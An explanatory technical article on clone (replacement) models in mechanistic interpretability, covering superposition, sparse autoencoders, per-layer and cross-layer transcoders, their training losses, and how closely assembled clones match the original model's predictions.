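# Clone Models for Tracing How a Language Model Produces an Answer

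## What a clone model is and why researchers build one

A clone model is a second neural network that researchers train to reproduce a language model's behaviour using parts that people can interpret. Researchers use it to explain how the language model (the original model) reached a particular answer. They trace the steps the clone takes to produce that answer, many of which have recognisable meanings, and then check whether the same steps matter in the original. A clone takes more compute to train and run than a network built only to do the same task, so nobody would deploy it as a product.

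Researchers need this detour because engineers design how a language model learns but do not choose what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to narrow this gap by describing the computation inside a network. Understanding why researchers resort to clones requires knowing roughly how a transformer works, since nearly all current language models are transformers.

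### How a transformer chooses the next word

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which is a running vector at each token position. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added.

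Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention carries information between positions. For each position, it computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much the position draws on each earlier one, and adds the weighted mixture of information from those positions. In "Mary lent John her bicycle because he", attention allows the position of "he" to receive information about John. The MLP layer processes one position at a time and consists of neurons, often tens of thousands of them. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its learned weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function that sets low totals to zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) state in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the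 neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Only the amount of that vector it adds varies from prompt to prompt.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a learned direction for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, called a logit. The model converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Explaining an answer therefore means explaining why each token in it received a higher logit than the other tokens.

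Anyone who has the model can record every activation (all the intermediate numbers, in both the residual stream and the neurons) and repeat the run at will, but the numbers come without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call them "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and trained a system that translates them into sentences. Each translation describes the model's state at one point, while a clone is meant to show how one state leads to the next.

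### Why neurons seemed unreadable

The neuron is the obvious unit to start from, but only some neurons are easy to interpret. As Barez and colleagues recount, researchers in the mid-2010s inspected recurrent networks, an older design that takes in text one step at a time, and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An explanation that lists a few hundred such neurons is of little help, because the reader cannot tell what each neuron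 was responding to in that case.

Two results from 2023 suggested that the problem was general. Cammarata describes both in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used a language model to write explanations of neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable.

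Polysemanticity was the main reason researchers gave up on neurons, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two more in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The way a model represents a concept appeared to change from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 20. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose *Circuit Tracing* set out the method behind most present clone models, described the mismatch between neurons and concepts as a major impediment to the whole programme. But they note that their procedure also runs on plain neurons and still yields useful insights.

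### Superposition, the proposed cause

Why would training produce such neurons at all? The most influential answer is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, worked the idea out in networks small enough to understand completely. In these networks the hidden vector *h* is a sum of directions, one for each feature, scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

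*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. If *n* is larger than *m*, some directions must overlap. This causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of any other active feature with a nearby direction.

Packing features this tightly works well only if they are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Suppose a network has to store two non-negative features in a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. It recovers the first feature by taking *h* when *h* is positive and zero otherwise, and the second by doing the same with −*h*. Both readings are exact unless the two features are present together. If each occurs independently on one token in a hundred, they collide on one token in ten thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,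 give the general result for two features in one dimension. As the features grow sparser, the error of a decoder with this cut-off at zero becomes negligible relative to the variation in the features, whereas a purely linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Rare features are therefore better suited to sharing space than frequent ones, which would collide too often and may need cleaner directions of their own.

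On this account, neurons are polysemantic because the network has more features than neurons, so a neuron has to take part in representing several of them. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves draw the implication that a polysemantic network can be regarded as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical network in which every neuron stands for one concept. A clone is in effect an attempt to build that larger network. It needs far more units than the original to undo the compression, if compression is what happened, and training pushes it to use very few of them at a time. The clones that Ameisen and colleagues made of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had up to 30 million units.

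The evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect from the start. Elhage and colleagues noted that their toy models, like real networks, had clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. Their theory also predicted that neurons would be heavily polysemantic where features are very sparse, which fitted the first MLP layer of language models. They thought superposition itself was likely to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that their findings about its geometry and how it arises in training would.

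Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out, when features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. For example, suppose a network has two neurons and two features. The first feature raises both neurons equally, and the second raises one neuron and lowers the other by the same amount. The two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and the network has room for both, yet each neuron responds to both features. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore cannot show whether a network lacks room for its features.

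Researchers now dispute the superposition hypothesis. Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples, including the cat-and-car neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical case for reading neurons directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that larger models need more neurons per token, even if they need a smaller share of the total. If neurons are legible enough, much of the original reason for building a second network disappears. But Ameisen and colleagues also justify clones on the practical ground that they give shorter and more readable explanations, which could hold even if many neurons turn out to be legible.

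### Where the name comes from

The term "clone model" comes from journalism. Will Douglas Heaven used it in "The new biologists", an article in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue, published online as "Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens". He was reporting a criticism by Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, that for all its discoveries, Anthropic is "only learning about the clone models" and not about the models people use. Heaven reports this in indirect speech, so the wording may be his and not Nanda's. Technical papers use the term "replacement model" for the main form that a clone takes. Nanda's objection applies under either name, and it is why a trace through a clone needs to be tested in the original model.

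Heaven's account simplifies by describing the second model as a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one place in the original model, rewrites them as a few active features and rebuilds the same activations from those features. It can show which concepts are present at that place. In 2024, Anthropic used one to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers turned the feature up, the model brought up the bridge in almost every response. But a sparse autoencoder only rebuilds the activations it receives and doesn't perform the original model's next step. Researchers who want to follow an answer from step to step need a readable substitute for each step, so Ameisen and colleagues chose transcoders, which take the input of an MLP layer and predict its output.

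A replacement model keeps most of the original, including its attention layers, and replaces only the MLP layers, so it isn't the wholly separate model the magazine describes. It also matches the original less closely than the magazine suggests in saying that it answers any prompt "more or less in the same way." In a test that left out tokens the original predicted easily, the best replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original half the time.

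### Other kinds of stand-in

Clones are easy to confuse with other models that stand in for a model, such as distilled students. A distilled student is a network, usually a smaller one, that engineers train on a large model's outputs so that they can offer similar answers at lower cost. Its neurons are no easier to read than its teacher's. A clone takes more computation, which researchers accept because it is easier to read. Researchers train the clone's transcoders to match the output of each MLP layer in the original, whereas a student can match its teacher's answers by computing them in any way that works. Matching each layer keeps the clone's computation closer to the original's, but doesn't guarantee that the two compute a layer's output in the same way.

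A clone also differs from an open model used as a proxy for a closed one. Companies keep the parameters of their strongest models private, so outside researchers often study a model with public parameters and assume that the findings carry over. Nobody trained the open model to match the closed one, so any likeness between them comes from similar designs and training data. Outside researchers cannot clone the closed model, because training a clone requires the original's internal activations. They can clone the open model, but any conclusion about the closed model then rests on two inferences, one from the clone to the open model and another from the open model to the closed one.

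Readable surrogates are older than language models. In the 1990s, some researchers extracted finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states, from trained recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues see this work as a forerunner of today's tracing research. Others in that decade fitted decision trees to neural networks, so that a person could follow a series of yes-or-no questions to reach the network's probable output.

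### The procedure in outline

Researchers first record the inputs and outputs of each MLP layer in the original model as it processes a large amount of text. They train transcoders to predict the outputs from the inputs, with a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. They then build the clone by replacing the MLP layers with the transcoders and adding corrections that make it match the original exactly on the prompt under study. To trace the answer, they compute how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the logit of the chosen token, discard the weak contributions, and draw the rest as an attribution graph. Finally, they test the graph by strengthening or suppressing its important features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as expected. When Ameisen and colleagues did this across a range of prompts, the changes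 generally agreed qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations.

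## Training the readable parts

The readable units of a clone model come from transcoders, which developed out of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both have an encoder, which turns an incoming vector into a long list of feature activations, and a decoder, which turns that list back into a vector. Researchers train the two decoders to produce different vectors.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

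An SAE takes a vector *x* of the original model's activations, such as the residual stream at one layer, and computes

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*′

The encoder matrix *E* has one row per feature, and multiplying it by *x* measures how far *x* points in each feature's direction. The constants *b* shift these measurements, and the function σ sets the low ones to zero, which gives the list of activations *f*. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is the direction that one feature adds to the output. The output *x̂* is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector *b*′. Training pushes *x̂* towards *x* while keeping most entries of *f* at zero. Without the push for sparsity, the network could copy its input using many small activations with no particular meaning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million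 features on the residual stream at Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, and found features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

To learn how an MLP layer turns one state into the next, a researcher could train one SAE before the layer and another after it, then look for which earlier features produce which later ones. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why the answer doesn't generalise across inputs. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one feature on another depends on the rest of the input. Suppose that on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames before the layer turns on a feature after it. The researcher still doesn't know whether Polish surnames always turn on the later feature, or whether English surnames would too.

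A transcoder's equations have the same form as an SAE's, with the MLP layer's input as *x*, but training compares the result with the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues minimised

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the feature activations, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector, the sum of its squared entries. The number *λ* sets how heavily training penalises activity. A trained transcoder can therefore take the layer's place. An SAE cannot, even if it reads the layer's output, because the MLP layer has to run first.

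Transcoders also give two features in different layers a direct connection, separate from anything attention carries between positions. Its strength is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads, so it is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar product to see which vocabulary tokens would most directly activate a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, all endings of European surnames and mostly Polish, so they could guess the feature's role without looking at any text that activated it.

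### A worked example

Suppose an MLP layer receives the input (1, 0.5) and outputs (2.1, 0.3), and a transcoder with two features must predict that output. Feature A reads the first coordinate and writes (2, 0) per unit of activation. Feature B reads the second coordinate and writes (0, 0.6) per unit. Each feature fires only if the value it reads exceeds its threshold, and A's threshold is low enough that A fires on this input.

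With B's threshold at 0.6, its reading of 0.5 is too low, so only A fires and the transcoder outputs (2, 0). The true output is (2.1, 0.3), so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This is 2.2% of the true output's squared length, which is 4.41 + 0.09 = 4.50. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 lets B fire at strength 0.5 and contribute (0, 0.3). The squared error drops to 0.01, about 0.2% of the squared length, but two features are now active instead of one.

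The L0 is the number of active features per token, averaged over many tokens. Whether training favours using B as well as A depends on the penalty for each active feature. If each one adds 0.05 to the loss, firing A alone gives a loss of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and firing both gives 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, so training favours both. If the penalty is above 0.09, training favours A alone. With both firing, an error of 0.01 remains because A writes 2 where the layer produced 2.1. Training could raise A's output to 2.1, but A writes in the same direction and proportion on every input, so its output would also rise on other inputs, where 2 may already be too much.

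### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues extended this design across the whole depth of the original model. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For layer *l*,

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*(1→*l*)*a*₁ + *D*(2→*l*)*a*₂ + … + *D*(*l*→*l*)*a*ₗ

Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream that the features read at layer *l*, *E*ₗ is the encoder matrix for that layer, and *a*ₗ lists the resulting activations. The matrix *D*(2→*l*) holds what each layer-2 feature writes to layer *l*, and the sum *ŷ*ₗ is the CLT's prediction of the true MLP output *y*ₗ. A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model therefore has one encoder vector and 16 decoder vectors, so it can write something different to each layer from 3 to 18. Because features from many layers contribute to each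 prediction, researchers have to train all the layers together.

JumpReLU is the threshold rule from the worked example. It returns a reading unchanged if the reading exceeds a threshold *θ*, and zero otherwise. Training sets a separate *θ* for each feature. With an ordinary cut-off at zero, the network can set weak readings to zero only by subtracting a constant from all of them, which also weakens the strong ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2* that JumpReLU avoids this by separating which features are active from how active they are.

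Ordinary gradients can't train the threshold, because moving it slightly changes nothing unless a reading lies right at the threshold, where the output jumps. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a "straight-through" gradient, which treats the jump as a gradual change for readings in a narrow band around the threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT to minimise the sum of two losses:

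reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖²

sparsity penalty = *λ* Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ₗᵢ‖ · *a*ₗᵢ)

The reconstruction loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers. In the penalty, *i* runs over the features of a layer, *a*ₗᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, and *d*ₗᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The product ‖*d*ₗᵢ‖ · *a*ₗᵢ measures how much the feature writes in total. If the penalty depended only on activations, the network could lower it by shrinking them and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

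The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active features, and *c* sets how soon it levels off. Anthropic's recipe uses *c* = 4. Feature A from the example writes a vector of length 2, so its penalty is tanh(8), or practically 1. Feature B writes a vector of length 0.3, so its penalty is tanh(1.2), about 0.83. A's vector is almost seven times as long as B's, but its penalty is only a fifth larger. If the penalty were proportional to size, A's would be almost seven times as large as B's, and training would keep pushing A's activation below the accurate value.

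Many features tend to die during training, which means that they stop firing and waste space. Anthropic's recipe, developed for SAEs and a multi-layer relative of them, starts with roughly 10,000 features firing on each input and raises *λ* gradually from zero over the whole run. It also adds a small penalty for staying below the threshold, which pushes silent features back towards it. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), which compares transcoder designs, warns that this penalty can keep useless features alive.

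### How closely the trained transcoders fit

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of increasing size on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, at an L0 of 88. For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had nearly twice the error, 21.7%, at an L0 of 235. In both CLTs, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on a typical token. These errors were measured with the transcoders receiving the original model's activations at every layer. In an assembled clone, one layer's error becomes part of the next layer's input.

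The error varies widely between layers, which an average over layers doesn't show. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the unexplained variance in each layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. Unexplained variance is the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP output around its mean. With ten active features in every layer, it was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. Researchers usually find the more abstract features in the middle layers, so the fit is worst in a part of the model that they especially want to understand.

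The training text also affects the fit. Ameisen and colleagues used only pretraining text for their research model, which had been trained on nothing else, but for Haiku they mixed in text from its later fine-tuning. Zhuo and colleagues left out tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which were the first in a sequence, both when training and when measuring error, so their error figures are weak evidence of the fit at those positions.

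### Choosing a design

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is the simpler alternative to a CLT. It writes only to the layer it reads from, so a clone needs one for every MLP layer. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) notes that PLTs often learn similar features in several layers. A CLT can represent a concept that recurs across layers once, with a feature that writes to each layer where it is needed. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 by replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on an answer a graph can trace through features rather than reconstruction error. CLTs generally scored higher, even with equal numbers of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse.

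PLTs are easier to train because researchers can train a few layers at a time. They also keep each computation in the layer where the original model performs it. In a CLT, features in early layers can perform computations that the original performs in later ones. When Zhuo and colleagues let training determine how active features were distributed across layers, the last layer of Qwen received an average of 0.90 per token and layer 3 received 13.8, although layer 3 was easy to reconstruct. A feature at layer 3 can write to every later layer with little added penalty. This makes the CLT efficient, but it also favors solutions that depart from the original's order of steps.

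Researchers can also build a CLT from single-layer transcoders, as McDougall and colleagues did for the two smallest of Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models. They chose features starting with the earliest layers and skipped later ones that closely matched a feature they had already chosen. When they joined the transcoders without this check, they got several features for the same concept.

More features reduce the error, but with sharply diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of features and L0 one at a time, holding the other fixed. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling L0 lowered it by about 9%. They tested only a fourfold range of each. If the trend for features continued beyond that range, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

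Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with 5–10 times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then discarding the unimportant ones for each prompt. Discarding features afterward probably works better than training with a stricter penalty because it takes the particular answer into account, while the penalty applies to all text alike.

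The main rival to JumpReLU is TopK, which keeps the *k* strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. It fixes L0 exactly, whereas a JumpReLU user has to find the right penalty by repeated training runs. Its drawback in a CLT is that the simplest version gives easy and hard layers the same number of active features. The method that Zhuo and colleagues introduced, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks the features of all layers together by the size of what they would write, and keeps the top 360 for each token. They compared it with three alternatives on Qwen, each with 32,768 features per layer:

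| Rule for choosing active features | L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers (one budget for a whole batch of tokens) | 289 | 29.04% | not reported |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

Sharing the budget across layers did slightly better than ordinary TopK. The unexplained variance fell by 1.3–1.6 percentage points in the hardest middle layers, but rose in each of the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 points. BatchTopK did slightly better than the others during training, at 26.98%. It lost that lead in use, when there is no batch to share a budget and each feature needs a fixed threshold. Researchers estimate the threshold from batches in which the feature fired. These tend to be the batches in which it was most active, so the estimate is too high and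 the feature fires too rarely.

The poor result for JumpReLU is harder to interpret because it may depend on the training method. Zhuo and colleagues used a penalty from *Gemma Scope 2* that pushes L0 toward a chosen target and weakens as L0 approaches it. In their runs, L0 stalled at 452 when the target was 360. Ameisen and colleagues had used the tanh penalty. With that penalty, Lindsey and colleagues found that JumpReLU was the best choice for CLTs, though it took more tuning. For SAEs, the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that most practitioners prefer BatchTopK because it is much easier to train, but attributes JumpReLU's difficulty to Google DeepMind's original training method and recommends Anthropic's. The comparison on Qwen is therefore evidence against one way of training JumpReLU, but it doesn't show how Cross-Layer TopK would compare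 with a well-tuned tanh version.

Some transcoders have a skip path, a matrix *S* that carries the input straight to the output:

output = *D* · TopK(*Ex* + *b*) + *Sx* + *b*′

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced the skip transcoder. Its skip path can handle the roughly linear part of what an MLP layer does, while the features handle the rest. Paulo and colleagues substituted different networks into Pythia-160M, a small open model, and measured how much its next-token prediction loss rose. With 32 active features, the loss rose by 1.10% for an SAE trained on the MLP outputs, 1.23% for a plain transcoder and 0.73% for a skip transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the skip path lowered reconstruction error in GPT-2, but it generally gave a worse replacement score. They suspect that the path passes along errors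 from earlier layers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the skip path gave some advantage, though less than a CLT did.

That result raises doubts about reconstruction error as a target. It treats all errors of the same size alike, though some will affect the answer far more than others. An obvious remedy is to train the transcoders on the clone's final predictions as well. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives equal weight to reconstruction error and three terms that compare output probabilities. Two of these terms require running the rest of both models from each layer, which takes a lot of compute. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 on its output probabilities, the divergence between the clone's predictions and the original's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also dropped, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues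 tried training on the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results. They kept reconstruction error as the target, and their open-source CLTs for GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model leave about 20–30% of the variance unexplained.

### Scoring whether people can read the features

A transcoder can have low error and low L0 and still consist of features that nobody understands, so the direct check is to have people judge the features. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained at one layer of the open model Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features and looked at the text that most strongly activated each one. Without knowing which network a feature came from, they judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. With 50 features from each, that difference could easily be chance, but the test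 gave no sign that transcoder features are harder to interpret than SAE features.

Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to interpret them. Paulo and colleagues showed one model 40 passages on which a feature fired and had it write an explanation of the feature. In three tests, a scoring model then used the explanation to judge whether the feature fired anywhere in a new passage (detection), to judge whether highlighted tokens were the ones on which it fired (fuzzing), and to predict how strongly it fired at each token (simulation). On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the plain transcoder scored 78.7% on detection and 85.4% on fuzzing, compared with 70.2% and 74.6% for the SAE. Adding the skip path raised both of the transcoder's scores slightly.

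Part of this lead may come from the two kinds of network reading different activations. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues trained read the MLP layer's output, while a transcoder reads the layer's input. Dunefsky and colleagues had deliberately used an SAE that also read the input, and they found it about as readable as the transcoder.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests that don't use the written explanation. In the sort test, Claude reads passages that strongly activate each of two features, then decides which feature a further passage would activate more. In the contrastive test, Claude first writes two sentences that are as alike as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as the placebo effect. If a feature fires on just one of the sentences, Claude then reads other passages that activate the feature and picks the sentence that activated it.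 Guessing would score 50% on either test.

Ameisen and colleagues applied these two tests to CLTs, PLTs and the original model's own neurons. Strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones, so to make the comparison fairer to the neurons, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. CLTs beat PLTs on every measure, including reconstruction error and L0, and both clearly beat the neurons at every threshold. Larger CLTs also scored higher.

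These scores are limited evidence of feature quality. Anthropic assumed that a lower training loss meant better features and chose, from a larger set of candidates, tests whose results improved as the loss fell. The tests therefore can't independently support that assumption. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score doesn't show that training has found the units the original model uses. The 2026 work on reading neurons directly also challenges the ranking of neurons below transcoders.

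## Assembling the clone and fitting it to one prompt

The replacement model uses trained transcoders in place of the MLP layers. It runs by itself and often predicts the same token as the original, but not always. Researchers therefore build a second version, corrected for the prompt they are studying, before tracing an answer.

### Running the clone

A forward pass is one run through the network to predict the next token. Both models start with the same vectors. Each layer of the clone runs attention with the original's parameters, but computes the attention patterns from the clone's own residual stream. The clone then adds the transcoders' prediction of the MLP layer's output to the residual stream, instead of the output itself. After the last layer, the clone calculates logits as the original does.

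Small errors grow from layer to layer because each layer works on what the earlier layers produced. In the worked example, with feature B silent, the transcoder predicts (2, 0) where the MLP layer outputs (2.1, 0.3). Leaving aside attention and normalisation, the next layer receives the sum of that output and the MLP layer's input, (1, 0.5). The sum is (3.1, 0.8) in the original and (3, 0.5) in the clone. Suppose the next layer's transcoder has a feature C that fires when the second coordinate exceeds 0.6. C would fire on the original's vector but doesn't fire on the clone's. The clone then lacks everything C would have written, which may be far more than the 0.3 missing at first.

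The transcoders are trained on the original model's activations, but in the assembled clone, later layers receive inputs that already contain errors. These inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the later transcoders' predictions are likely to get worse. Attention can also copy the errors to later positions, or draw on the wrong positions because of them.

Researchers can instead train the transcoders together inside the running clone, so that each adjusts to the others' errors. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried this end-to-end training on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The transcoders overfitted to their training objective and did less well when the evaluation differed from it. Their features also seemed less coherent than those of transcoders trained layer by layer, based on a test where a language model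 had to spot the one passage that didn't activate a feature.

### How closely the predictions match

The simplest measure is top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which the clone and the original give the highest probability to the same next token. Ameisen and colleagues measured it on short passages from a public collection of text, keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One passage about an optical fibre ends at the word "optically", and the next word is "coupled". Agreement rose with the number of features, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer ones (PLTs). The best clone of the 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features, agreed with the original on 50% of the prompts.

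This figure doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text, because the test left out two kinds of token. The confidence limit removed easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often. The other condition removed tokens that the original got wrong. The original was probably less sure of these, so a small error could more easily change the top token. The original was right on every test prompt, so the clone was wrong on half of them. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result.

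Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how Qwen3 models store and retrieve facts when they serve as an AI agent's memory. They give 98.7% for a clone of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family, and between 97.3% and 98.7% for clones of three larger models. The clones used PLTs with 163,840 features per layer. The smallest clone had about 4.6 million features in total, less than half as many as the 18-layer clone, and a simpler design, so better transcoders seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

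The prompts probably account for much of it. Each gives the model one of three memory operations to carry out and stops partway through a line of structured output, leaving few plausible continuations. For one operation, the model has to continue with ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Two networks can agree on such a token much more easily than on the next word of a patent. The sample was also small, at 50 prompts per operation or 150 per model, so the gap between 97.3% and 98.7% amounts to two prompts. Mao and colleagues needed the test to argue that their failure to find certain mechanisms in the smallest model wasn't due to a poor clone. Prompts like those they were studying suited that purpose, but the results are little evidence of how the clone would do on other text.

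Top-1 agreement also ignores every token except the winner. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original gives token *t* the probability *P*(*t*) and the clone gives it *Q*(*t*), then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₜ *P*(*t*) · ln(*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*))

The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It becomes large when the clone gives very little probability to a token that the original finds likely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original gives them 60% and 40%:

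| Clone's probabilities | Same top token as the original | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | yes | 0.005 |
| 45% and 55% | no | 0.045 |
| 99% and 1% | yes | 1.18 |

The clone in the bottom row passes the top-1 test, but its probabilities are much further from the original's than those of the clone that fails.

KL figures also depend on the prompts and on which tokens researchers count. Mao and colleagues found average divergences between 0.0004 and 0.0026, counting only the 100 tokens with the highest logits. The GPT-2 clones that Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned had divergences of 0.20 to 0.33, more than 75 times as large. Other work reports neither measure. Draye and colleagues give a replacement score of about 0.8 for their clones of GPT-2 and a small Llama model, but this score doesn't measure how often the clones predict the original's top token.

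Reconstruction error also cannot replace a measure of output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a replacement model of Gemma 3 4B from Gemma's own neurons. They kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero and passed the result through a learned linear map. This model had a lower KL divergence than one built from transcoders, despite a substantially higher reconstruction error. Further additions to the map reduced the reconstruction error but not the divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison favoured the neurons in one respect, because the map was trained directly to lower KL divergence, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs.

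### Expressing the damage as lost training compute

We can't tell from a divergence of 0.2 alone how much of the original's ability the clone has lost. The same is true of a rise in prediction loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often compare this rise with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Suppose the original's loss is 2.0, inserting an SAE raises it to 2.5, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 12. The SAE then "recovers" 95% of the loss. That percentage is high only because zeroing the activations does so much damage, and a model with a loss of 2.5 may still be far weaker than one with a loss of 2.0.

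In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq proposed a different way to evaluate SAEs, by estimating how much compute it would take to train a model that performs only as well as the original does with the SAE inserted. The best result he knew of came from an SAE with 16 million features at a single layer of GPT-4. With that SAE inserted, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Clones replace many layers at once, so their errors can build up more.

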